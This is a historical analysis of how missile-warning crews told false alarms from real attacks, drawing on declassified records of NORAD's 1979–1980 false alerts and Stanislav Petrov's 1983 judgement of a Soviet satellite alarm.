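# Telling malfunction, spoofing and genuine attack apart in ambiguous nuclear warning data

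## What does a missile-warning centre see, and what could an odd reading mean?

A missile-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a country uses to detect missiles launched at it. The US system reports to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach North America from Russia, and one fired from a submarine off the coast can arrive in 15 minutes or less, so the people on watch have minutes to judge what they see.

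An odd reading might be missiles that appear on one display but not another, a missile count that keeps changing, or a single launch on a quiet night. The crew then has to work out whether the cause is an attack, a harmless event that resembles one, a fault in its own equipment, or faked data.

Much of the public detail about how crews do this dates from the early 1980s, after false alarms in 1979 and 1980 prompted questions from Congress. Newer documents confirm the general design but contain less detail about timing.

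### From the satellite to the command post

Satellites usually give the first sign of a launch by picking up the heat of the burning rocket motor, which the system compares with the heat signatures of earlier launches. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed high enough. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, described two main groups of radars: an older chain facing the Arctic for land-based missiles, and the newer Pave Paws radars, which watched the oceans for submarine-launched ones. The division of labour remains the same, although the equipment has changed. The US Space Force now runs seven ground radars and three constellations of satellites, according to its directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (Space Operations Command, 2022).

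Marsh's 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, describes how a warning signal passes from a satellite to the command posts. The satellite relays the signal to a ground station, where a computer analyses it and shows the result to an operator. The computer then sends a message to the command posts, which check that it really came from the station. Meanwhile, the sensors keep tracking the object and sending updates.

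Four command posts received these messages in the 1980s: NORAD's, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; that of Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. As Hart and Goldwater explained, the satellites and the Pave Paws radars fed all four posts directly, while every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the result. NORAD also sent out its own analysis of any submarine-launched attack. An officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two separately computed pictures of such an attack, but he had only NORAD's analysis of what the Arctic radars detected.

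Warning data passed through NORAD's computers between the sensors and that officer's screen. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, one set of computers processed the data and another formatted and routed the messages. The auditors called the second set the most critical element of the system because it controlled all communications. A fault in that set could make missiles appear on a distant screen even when every sensor was working properly.

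Screens could also disagree when nothing had broken. GAO's later audit, *Attack Warning* (1986), found that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts did not process and display data identically. Two posts could have assessed the same attack differently, and the auditors expected some momentary confusion about its size. A mismatch between displays is a reason to suspect a fault, but it doesn't prove one.

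Marsh also put rough times on each step. In minutes after launch, they come out as follows:

| Step | Land-based missile (30-minute flight) | Submarine-launched missile (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick report of a possible launch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fuller report, with launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
| Computers label it threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second detection, usually by radar | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
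| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Time left for the President to decide | 17 to 21 minutes | 0 to 3 minutes |

The last row allows three minutes for carrying out an order to launch American missiles in reply. If that took six minutes, the maximum Marsh gave, the President would have 14 to 18 minutes in the first case and none in the second. If a submarine fired from 500 miles out instead of 1,000, the President would have no time, whether carrying out the order took three minutes or six.

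These figures are illustrative and four decades old, and an ambiguous reading would take longer than they suggest. Marsh assumed that communications stayed intact, and she left sabotage and human error out of the model. She noted that the initial two-minute period runs longer if the system cannot immediately tell a natural phenomenon from a launch, or if somebody telephones a ground station to confirm a display.

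### Why odd readings never stop

US Strategic Command, which has taken over Strategic Air Command's role, set out the work of warning in an instruction numbered SI 534-16. It issued the instruction in 2011 and released a censored copy in 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a research group that had filed a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, goes through it in detail and warns that Strategic Command may since have superseded it. (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation.)

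The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a launch or a nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction of flight to work out whether the event threatens US interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer or by voice.

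Each role involves some anomalous reports. Strategic Command can adjust their rate, but it says the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Hart and Goldwater had described the underlying trade-off thirty years earlier. A detector sensitive enough to catch every launch will also pick up some of the other things in the atmosphere and on the ground that give off heat much as a missile does.

The right balance depends on what the warning is for. Hayes points out that the instruction sets it differently for two groups of users who share many of the same satellites. Commanders in a war zone, facing short-range missiles, want the fastest possible report and accept more false reports to get it. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America has to be "unambiguous". The instruction repeats that word so often that Hayes wonders whether its drafters had lost touch with how degraded real information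 usually is.

In peacetime, an operator of the war-zone system must take two separate actions to release a launch report, which guards against accidental reports. In a crisis, the site commander may cut this to one. That saves time, but it removes the safeguard when people are most likely to believe an accidental report.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main defence against a misleading sensor is dual phenomenology, which means checking a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar bounces radio waves off solid objects, so something harmless would have to resemble a missile in two unrelated ways at once to pass both checks. Reflected sunlight may look like a rocket motor to the satellite, but it gives the radar nothing to track. Falling space debris that looks like a missile on radar has no burning motor for the satellite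 to detect.

A second satellite is a weaker check because it also detects heat, so it shares some of the first one's weaknesses. SI 534-16 calls for "stereo" coverage of war zones, in which two infrared sensors view the same area from different angles. This helps to locate a missile and identify its type.

Space Operations Command treats the radar check as necessary. Its directive states that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, go further, writing that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. That seems to conflict with the record if "alert" includes the first precautions. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum that the Secretary of Defense sent to President Carter, explained that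 Strategic Air Command had to raise the readiness of its bombers on any indication of missiles, however unlikely. The bombers were on the ground and needed time to escape. The two-sensor rule makes more sense as a requirement for concluding that an attack is under way than for early precautions such as starting bomber engines.

The check also takes time, because the radar has to wait for the missile to come into view. In Marsh's figures, that wait takes up three to seven minutes of a submarine-launched missile's twelve-minute flight. Marsh also noted that if a satellite and a radar place the same launch in different spots, the system may show two launches, and that with debris about, four or five missiles can look like thirty.

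Dual phenomenology also tests only the sensors. The heat signal and the radar track both pass through computers and communication links before reaching a commander, and a single fault or intrusion there could corrupt both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent indicators go wrong together.

### Three levels of call

When something appears, the command posts talk to each other. In the 1980s they did so in three stages.

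The first was the Missile Display Conference, a call among the duty officers at the four posts. These calls were routine, and many concerned only a change in a sensor's setup. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, while the Pentagon convened the call, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites to find out whether the launch was a valid threat. Other sections at Cheyenne Mountain also made checks. Marsh listed a space centre, which compared the reading with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects in orbit; a solar centre, which reported activity on the sun; and an intelligence centre, which might know of a planned missile test.

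If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started preliminary steps to protect the forces. The last stage, the Missile Attack Conference, added the President. Nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference when Marsh wrote in 1985. The names may have changed since, as SI 534-16 refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

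The commander's confidence assessment determined whether a case moved from the second stage to the third. Marsh described it as a statement of high or low confidence in what the sensors showed. The grade depended largely on dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by more than one family of sensors. Such confirmation earned a "high", which brought in the President. The assessment did not state the probability that an attack was under way, and it left the President to weigh the scale of what had been detected. Marsh thought a mass launch would be fairly easy to read as an attack, but that a single missile reported with high confidence would be extremely difficult to decide about.

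The assessment still matters as much as it did. A deputy commander of NORAD told Canadian members of parliament that it is a judgement of whether the missile "is an attack or something else", and that what happens next depends on it (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

### What the something else could be

An odd reading has four basic explanations. The first is a genuine attack, in which the system has detected missiles launched at the country.

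An odd reading may instead be a misidentified event, a real object or natural phenomenon that the system or its operators take for an attack. Examples include sunlight, decaying rocket bodies and other countries' missile tests. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and the path of one seemed to point towards the United States. GAO explained that such a projection of possible impact points is called a threat fan. The sensors had detected a real missile, but the inference about where it was going was wrong.

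A malfunction is a false indication caused by hardware, software or human error inside the warning system, and it can occur when nothing is in the sky. Examples include a failed circuit and a person feeding practice data into a live computer.

Spoofing means deliberately making the system show something false, through its sensors, links or computers. It hardly appears in the older documents. Hart and Goldwater's summary of the sources of uncertainty listed physical phenomena that resemble a launch, misreadings of real launches, and equipment failure, but not deliberate deception. By 2022 Space Operations Command was requiring its warning units to protect their systems against "man-made threats" and assigning a cyber squadron to defend the satellites and ground stations.

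These explanations can also occur together, so proving that one indication is false does not prove that no attack is coming. Such a combination is probably the most awkward possibility for a crew. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had coped well with false data in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. They had noticed an air of confusion at the command posts even after everyone agreed that the data were wrong, and they worried that searching for the source of an error might occupy people who should be watching for missiles.

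### Whether it is false, and why

Recognising that a warning is false is different from error attribution, which means establishing what caused the error, though people often confuse the two. A crew can recognise a false warning without knowing its cause. Suppose the command post shows missiles but the sensor site, when someone calls, shows none. That is strong evidence that the indication arose somewhere after the sensor, but the crew still can't tell whether a worn-out component or an intruder put it there, since both would leave the sensor's own screen blank.

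SI 534-16 reflects the same split. The procedures Hayes quotes define a "false report" as a released report of a missile event that did not meet the release criteria or did not happen. This includes reports caused by a glint of sunlight, a broken circuit or a forgery. The unit responsible must cancel a false report at once, whatever its cause.

The people involved need these answers at different speeds. The bomber force has to act before it has either. In June 1980, by Brown's account, Strategic Air Command told its crews within the first two minutes to start their engines, and the command centres recognised the indication as false within two to three minutes. Acting first was tolerable because crews can shut engines down again. NORAD's commander needs to know whether the warning is real by the time he states his confidence in it, six to ten minutes after launch on Marsh's figures, and the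 President needs to know immediately afterwards. Neither has to know which component failed. The engineers who must prevent a recurrence need to know that, but they can take days or weeks. A government that suspects another state of planting the data can also take that long, and will want firm proof before it accuses anyone.

The watch crew is in a harder position, because it needs at least a rough idea of the cause within minutes to know how far to trust the next reading. If sunlight caused a satellite's false reading, the rest of the system is sound. If a circuit failed, the crew can switch to a backup and ignore one channel. If someone is faking data, the backup may be compromised too, and the false alarm may be meant to distract from something else. SI 534-16 allows a war-zone warning unit with a system-level problem to disable its own outgoing reports until the problem is corrected.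 That is sensible for a broken circuit, but if an intruder caused the problem, silence may be what the intruder wanted.

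## How did American crews recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

False alarms rarely reached senior officers. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, and another 147 to judge a possible threat to North America. Only four cases led to a Threat Assessment Conference, on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 15 March and 3 June 1980. Two more false alarms, on 28 May and 6 June 1980, came from the same fault as the one on 3 June but did not reach that stage.

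By the usual account, the sensors had detected something real in October and March, and people or computers misinterpreted it. In the other four cases, the false data came from NORAD's own computers, and no sensor had detected anything. That difference largely determined how the crews recognised the false alarms. Checking whether the sensors have detected anything can reveal false data inside a computer, but it can't help when a radar really is tracking an object.

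### Real objects, wrong conclusions

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that he heard one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system", and Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

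The rules then required the duty officer at the Pentagon to start a NUCFLASH conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Both reasons were weaker than they sound. A second radar is a good check for a malfunction in the first, but not for falling debris, which any radar with a view of it could track. The infrared satellites would have been a better check, but Odom's memorandum doesn't mention them. Waiting for the impact would settle the question only after a real warhead had arrived.

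The words "high confidence" didn't help either. Odom recalled that a few weeks earlier another radar had accurately reported a track with high confidence, but it was tracking a space object whose orbit was decaying.

The cause was less clear at the time than later accounts suggest. Two days after the alarm, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that it was still undetermined. Investigators had no evidence of a malfunction. A Soviet object in a decaying orbit was possible, but further work had made this look less probable, and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body in low orbit that was close to decay, but did not say what had changed the investigators' minds. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), which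 introduces declassified records on the incident, also calls it a false alarm.

GAO was inconsistent about the date of the alarm from this radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon. It listed the alarm under 3 October 1979, but on the next page blamed the same radar for the false alert of 15 March 1980. The October date is correct, because Odom was writing within hours of the October call.

Soviet submarines set off the March alarm with training launches near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The documents give both 14 and 15 March as the date because it was the evening of the 14th in Washington and already the 15th by Greenwich time. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that launches from there were not unusual. But this time one missile's threat fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

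Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later the Pentagon convened the Threat Assessment Conference, and the President's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once the participants knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast.

Dual phenomenology did not help in this case because the launch was real. The crews needed to track the missile for longer, because a few seconds of flight are compatible with many destinations, and the possibilities narrow as the flight continues. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but after listening to the call he judged it prudent.

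Odom wrote of two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater reported four, as did GAO. Odom may have counted only the missiles that the conference was discussing.

### A realistic attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD showed a mass attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff at Cheyenne Mountain had scheduled a test of new warning software that day, using a simulated Third World War on an off-line backup system. Part of the simulation leaked into the live system, which automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

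The best account of what followed is Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed to Brzezinski to forward. Brown admitted that NORAD's operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, and that they started mass-raid procedures. The Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference at the same time.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's own staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none of them. According to Brown, the conference had conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

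By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

The government gave its allies a more reassuring account. *TNF* (1979), a U.S. Department of State telegram to the American mission at NATO, instructed diplomats to explain that the test data had been "almost immediately recognized as spurious" and to stress how reliable the controls were. It was sent shortly before a NATO decision on new missiles. Brown's admission to the President about NORAD's staff is more believable, as he had no obvious reason to make the episode look worse than it was.

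Sources disagree more seriously about what NORAD had concluded after eight minutes. The National Security Archive, in the heading to another of its collections, says NORAD had concluded that an "Attack Was Underway", with 1,400 missiles on the screens. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD concluded at eight minutes that no strategic attack was under way.

The second version is much more likely. It fits Brown's report, in which the conference had rejected the warning before the eight minutes were up, and it fits what happened next, since nobody convened a Missile Attack Conference. The two accounts are so close in wording that the first may simply have lost a "no" somewhere. The remaining gap between six minutes and eight could be the time between the participants' conclusion and NORAD's formal statement, although no document confirms this. (The figures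 of 200 and 1,400 missiles don't necessarily conflict, because Brown was counting only submarine-launched ones.)

#### The wrong tape

The popular explanation is that somebody put the wrong tape into a computer. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that a technician inserted a training tape by mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it was a test disk, and that NORAD realised the error in three minutes.

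The Archive calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD was deliberately running the simulation as part of a test, and the test data reached the live displays by mistake. The crews took about six minutes to establish that the attack was false, but nobody worked out exactly how the data had reached the displays. In March 1980, after four months of investigation, engineers still could not reproduce the failure of the device involved, a Message Generator Recorder, according to NORAD's commander (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

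#### The call at three in the morning

Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, told the best-known story about these alarms in his memoirs, which the Archive quotes. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so the Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979.

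The details fit 3 June 1980 better. That alarm happened in the middle of the night in Washington, and the false count at Strategic Air Command rose from 200 to 2,020, which is close to Gates's figures. Odom listened to the conference call that night and later called it "Eerie", a remark the Archive quotes elsewhere.

But the June alarm does not fully match Gates's story either. The conference that brought in people at Odom's level began 24 minutes after the first false display, when the command posts already believed the data were wrong. It is therefore unlikely that the count rose from one call to the next while Brzezinski waited. Gates was retelling, years later, what Brzezinski had told him, and the story probably combines two alarms, with the cause from November and the hour and the numbers from June.

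In November 1979 the *New York Times* reported that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter about this, among other things. The Archive treats the report as misleading because of the call to Brzezinski, but if that call came in June 1980, the newspaper's sources may have been right.

#### Two more leaks of test data

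Test data reached live systems twice more the following March, and hardly anyone noticed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, during trials of a new Pave Paws radar on the West Coast, a computer treated one simulated target as real, and NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference within about a minute. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite warning system, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, which sent test data out as real.

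The second case, in March, had a similar cause to the one in November, but this time the crews already knew that a test was running and did not have to work out from the data that the attack was false, as they had in November. The organisers had notified every participant 72 hours ahead, put warning lights on at NORAD and kept a telephone line open to all the users. Everyone concerned recognised the mistake at once, and no forces reacted. The drawback of advance notice is that a crew expecting test data might also dismiss a real warning that arrived during the test.

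### False counts in May and June 1980

The next three alarms all came from one device at NORAD. Brown described them to Carter on 7 June in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The first false alarm of 1980, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the Arctic radars, and at nearly the same time the one at the alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper by a NORAD staff officer, reports that the screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed nothing. The numbers vanished before anyone had time to act on them. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the fault when it recurred six days later.

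That was not especially careless by the standards of the time. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of such events until June 1980.

The alarm on 3 June went on for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater put its start at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Budura's clock times don't match theirs, but the intervals in the various accounts agree well enough to combine:

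| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes before | The Pentagon's display shows missiles, but not threatening ones |
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later about 200 |
| About 2 | Strategic Air Command orders its crews to board their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
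| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a Missile Display Conference |
| 18 | The false displays stop |
| 18 to 24 | NORAD switches off its output to the other posts |
| 24 | The Pentagon convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
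| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD soon after the first numbers appeared, and NORAD replied that it had no indication of any launch. The command had its crews start their engines as a precaution. Its display then cleared for a while, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon adds that the President's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off. By the time it got there, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told it to hold.

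Just after the first conference began, a display showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. People in the Pentagon could tell this was wrong because they had not been hit.

Budura recorded that NORAD assessed the data as false during that first conference. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts were convinced the data were false. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer then escalated to the more serious kind of conference. According to the senators, this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

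The Pacific Command aircraft took off because the duty officer had convened a Threat Assessment Conference. The National Security Archive notes that it stayed up for several hours, although NORAD had found the warning false before takeoff. The officers on the call could reject the data much faster than they could stop the procedures it had started. A few minutes before the call ended, Atlantic Command, an outside headquarters, added to the confusion with its own mistaken report of submarine-launched missiles.

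The third alarm came on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was looking for the cause of the second. Its engineers had returned the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error, and had installed a software trap to catch it. The error recurred, but the trap failed to stop it.

Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. A few seconds later the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. After two minutes Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference. NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later.

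False numbers kept appearing until the fourteenth minute, and Strategic Air Command held its alert until the seventeenth. The bomber force therefore stood down only three minutes after its screens stopped showing an attack, though even that seems slow given that the command centers had known for three days that the system was producing errors.

GAO listed the 6 June alarm among the Threat Assessment Conferences, which seems to be a mistake. Hart and Goldwater left it out of their list, and the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that the alarm stayed below that level. It also reports that the President's airborne command post did not move this time.

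Officials told the press that both June alerts lasted three minutes before other information showed them to be false, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*. The initial doubt did last about that long, but the alerts themselves took 33 minutes and 17 minutes to end.

### Twos in place of zeros

The fault was in a smaller computer that turned the results from NORAD's main computers into messages for the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater called it a communications multiplexer.

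NORAD had the device send messages constantly, even when there was nothing to report, to check that the lines to the other posts were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles.

In May and June a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A count of 000could become 002 or 200, and 0000 could become 2020. The errors were random, affecting different parts of the message at different times, and different command posts received different errors. Because routine line checks used the same format as attack warnings, one wrong digit was enough to turn a check into a warning.

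Random 2s don't account for everything the crews saw. The figures of 9,000 missiles on 28 May and 6 missiles on 6 June contain no 2s. In the usual binary codes for digits, one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2, but it takes two to turn a 0 into a 6 or a 9. The same chip might have produced these figures too, but neither Brown nor the senators explained them.

NORAD's own display showed no missiles throughout, because its data came by another route that bypassed the faulty device. When Strategic Air Command telephoned, NORAD could therefore answer that it had no sign of a launch, which pointed to a fault somewhere on the way out of Cheyenne Mountain. Its officers could tell callers that the missiles were not real, but they could not identify the source of the error because NORAD had no means of seeing what it was sending to the others.

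NORAD's screens showed no missiles in June, which probably also explains why it launched no fighters. In November, its screens had shown an attack and it had launched them. The National Security Archive takes the difference as a sign that NORAD had learned from the earlier alarm, which is possible but a less simple explanation.

### Three reasons to disbelieve the data

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that they had rejected the June data on three grounds:

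1. The sensors had not detected any missiles.
2. The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would be expected to produce.
3. The command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

American crews recognised the false alarms mainly because the warning sensors were not detecting an attack. Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers knew "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could check warnings of submarine-launched missiles themselves because they had their own direct sensor feeds.

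The lack of confirmation from other sensors was weaker evidence of a false alarm for the 2,020 land-based missiles that the Arctic radars had supposedly detected, because an officer in Nebraska had only the satellites and NORAD's word to go on. The absence of a detection is also informative only if the sensors are working, and Brown noted in his November report that both the satellites and the radars were operating normally at the time.

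The second ground depends on knowing what an attack should look like. In a real attack, the missile count would not rise from 2 to 200 in eighteen seconds, drop to zero, and then reach 2,020 missiles of a different kind six minutes later. But this is a judgement about what the Soviet Union would plausibly do, and an attack that began in an unexpected way could look just as odd to a crew trained on the most likely scenarios.

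Crews could easily check the third ground, the mismatch between the posts' displays, by telephone. GAO had found that the posts' computers might display the same attack somewhat differently, but differences in processing could not explain why one post showed 2,000 missiles and another showed 6. A gap that large suggested that something was corrupting the data after the routes to the posts divided.

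Two of these grounds were missing in November 1979. The false data came from a simulation written to look like a Soviet attack, so the missiles appeared in a sensible order and in believable numbers. The simulation had entered NORAD's system before the results went out, so it reached the other posts too. Wright points out that this is why the alarm didn't look like a local glitch.

The remaining evidence was that the sensors had detected no attack. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's version with the data they received directly, and NORAD could ask its radar sites, which reported no attack. Wright adds that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so people were sceptical from the start. NORAD's briefers later told Hart that they had thought almost from the outset that the warning was very probably false, but they had an interest in saying so,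 and NORAD's fighters had still taken off.

The June 1980 false alarm was easier to recognise than the one in November 1979, because random errors produced impossible numbers and made the data differ between command posts. In November the data showed a complete and consistent attack, and without the direct lines from the sensors, the crews would have had little evidence against it except the political calm.

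## Why did a Soviet officer judge the 1983 satellite alarm false, and how good were his reasons?

When NORAD's computers produced false attack warnings, American officers could check them against sensors that had detected nothing. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had a harder problem on 26 September 1983 because the false alarm began in the sensor itself. He was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet early-warning satellites, when one of them reported five American missiles. He correctly judged the alarm false within about five minutes.

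Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews from the 1990s onward. An important early one was David Hoffman's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (The Washington Post, 1999). The best check on Petrov's account is Поздеев (2019), in *Зона ответственности* (Pozdeyev, *Zone of Responsibility*), a Russian memorial volume that reprints the recollections of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces, and of other officers.

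### The night in the bunker

Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded and a panel lit up with the word "Start", meaning a launch. According to the Sun Journal, which quoted Petrov, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked at him, and he told them over the intercom to sit down and keep working. The system showed one Minuteman missile leaving an American base, then four more. Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike".

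Petrov told Hoffman that a report of a single launch did not usually go straight to the General Staff, but this time the reports came so fast that the system alerted the General Staff automatically before he could judge them. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had landed.

The BBC also writes that Petrov broke his instructions by deciding not to report the launches. That is misleading, since in the same interview he describes telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit, writes in Pozdeyev's volume that Petrov and his crew followed their written instructions correctly.

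Accounts differ on how far the alarm travelled. Votintsev writes that Petrov kept the false data from reaching even the next level up, the command post of the whole warning system. Sobinov says that the data did reach that post and that Petrov then reported they were false. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a thinly sourced online list, matches Sobinov's account but adds that no warning went on to the outside command posts. Sobinov's claim that the data reached the warning system's command post is the most believable, because he arrived at the bunker soon afterwards and the admission does his unit no credit. Only Petrov says that the alert reached the General Staff. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, considered this possible because his account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

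Votintsev also puts the alarm in July and says it falsely reported a mass launch. Sobinov gives the night of 25 to 26 September and mentions only single missiles, which fits Petrov's account. Votintsev published his recollections ten years later and probably misremembered. The number of missiles reported matters because Petrov's best-known reason depended on it.

### How sunlight passed for a missile

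The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, or "eye", and looked sideways at the edge of the Earth, whereas American warning satellites look down at its whole surface. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a missile five or ten miles up would stand out against the black of space. The air would absorb much of the sunlight reflected from clouds or snow, which would have to cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellite.

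There were practical reasons too. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, notes that the Soviet Union lacked suitable sensors for looking down. A satellite kept permanently above the United States would also have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory.

Each Oko satellite instead followed a long, narrow orbit that took it nearly 40,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere twice a day. It could see a Minuteman missile against space only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out. Each satellite could therefore watch for roughly six hours a day. Four satellites could cover the missile fields in turn, but the designers planned for nine so that several could watch at once and the sun would be less likely to blind them all. Podvig's list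 of launches and lifetimes implies that seven were working that September. One had stopped in August, and another, launched in July, had never reached its working orbit.

Forden and colleagues reconstructed the geometry of the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on the line between it and the sun. They suggest that high clouds over Montana, with little air above them to absorb the light, reflected sunlight toward the satellite at a shallow angle. As one cloud after another caught the light, the system counted new launches. The satellite's sideways view was supposed to suppress reflected sunlight, but in this alignment it greatly increased it.

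Forden and colleagues call their explanation a guess based on their own analysis. Other accounts also attribute the alarm to the sun and the software but are vaguer about the mechanism. Votintsev wrote that the program was not ready for heightened solar activity, which could mean flares rather than reflections. Podvig blames software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. The following year the Soviet Union added a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, which Forden and colleagues take as support for their explanation because it gave a second viewing angle. But the satellite was also a useful backup for a fleet that kept breaking down, so its addition is weak evidence about what caused the alarm.

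If the sun was the cause, the alarm was a misidentified event, although Petrov had reported a malfunction.

### What the reliability checks tested

The false missiles passed every level of checks the system required before confirming a target. Petrov told the BBC that there were 28 or 29 levels, while the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* gives the number as more than 30.

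The interviews contain no account of what each check tested. Petrov described the checks as steps that followed the identification of a target, and Hoffman wrote that the computer weighed the satellite's signal against static. The checks therefore seem to have measured how closely the signal resembled a missile launch, and a bright reflection from the right place resembled one closely enough to pass. The thirty checks were not independent, because they all tested the same light, and anything that imitated a missile well enough to pass one might pass the rest. The "highest" rating described the quality of the signal, not its cause, much as NORAD's "high confidence" had in October 1979.

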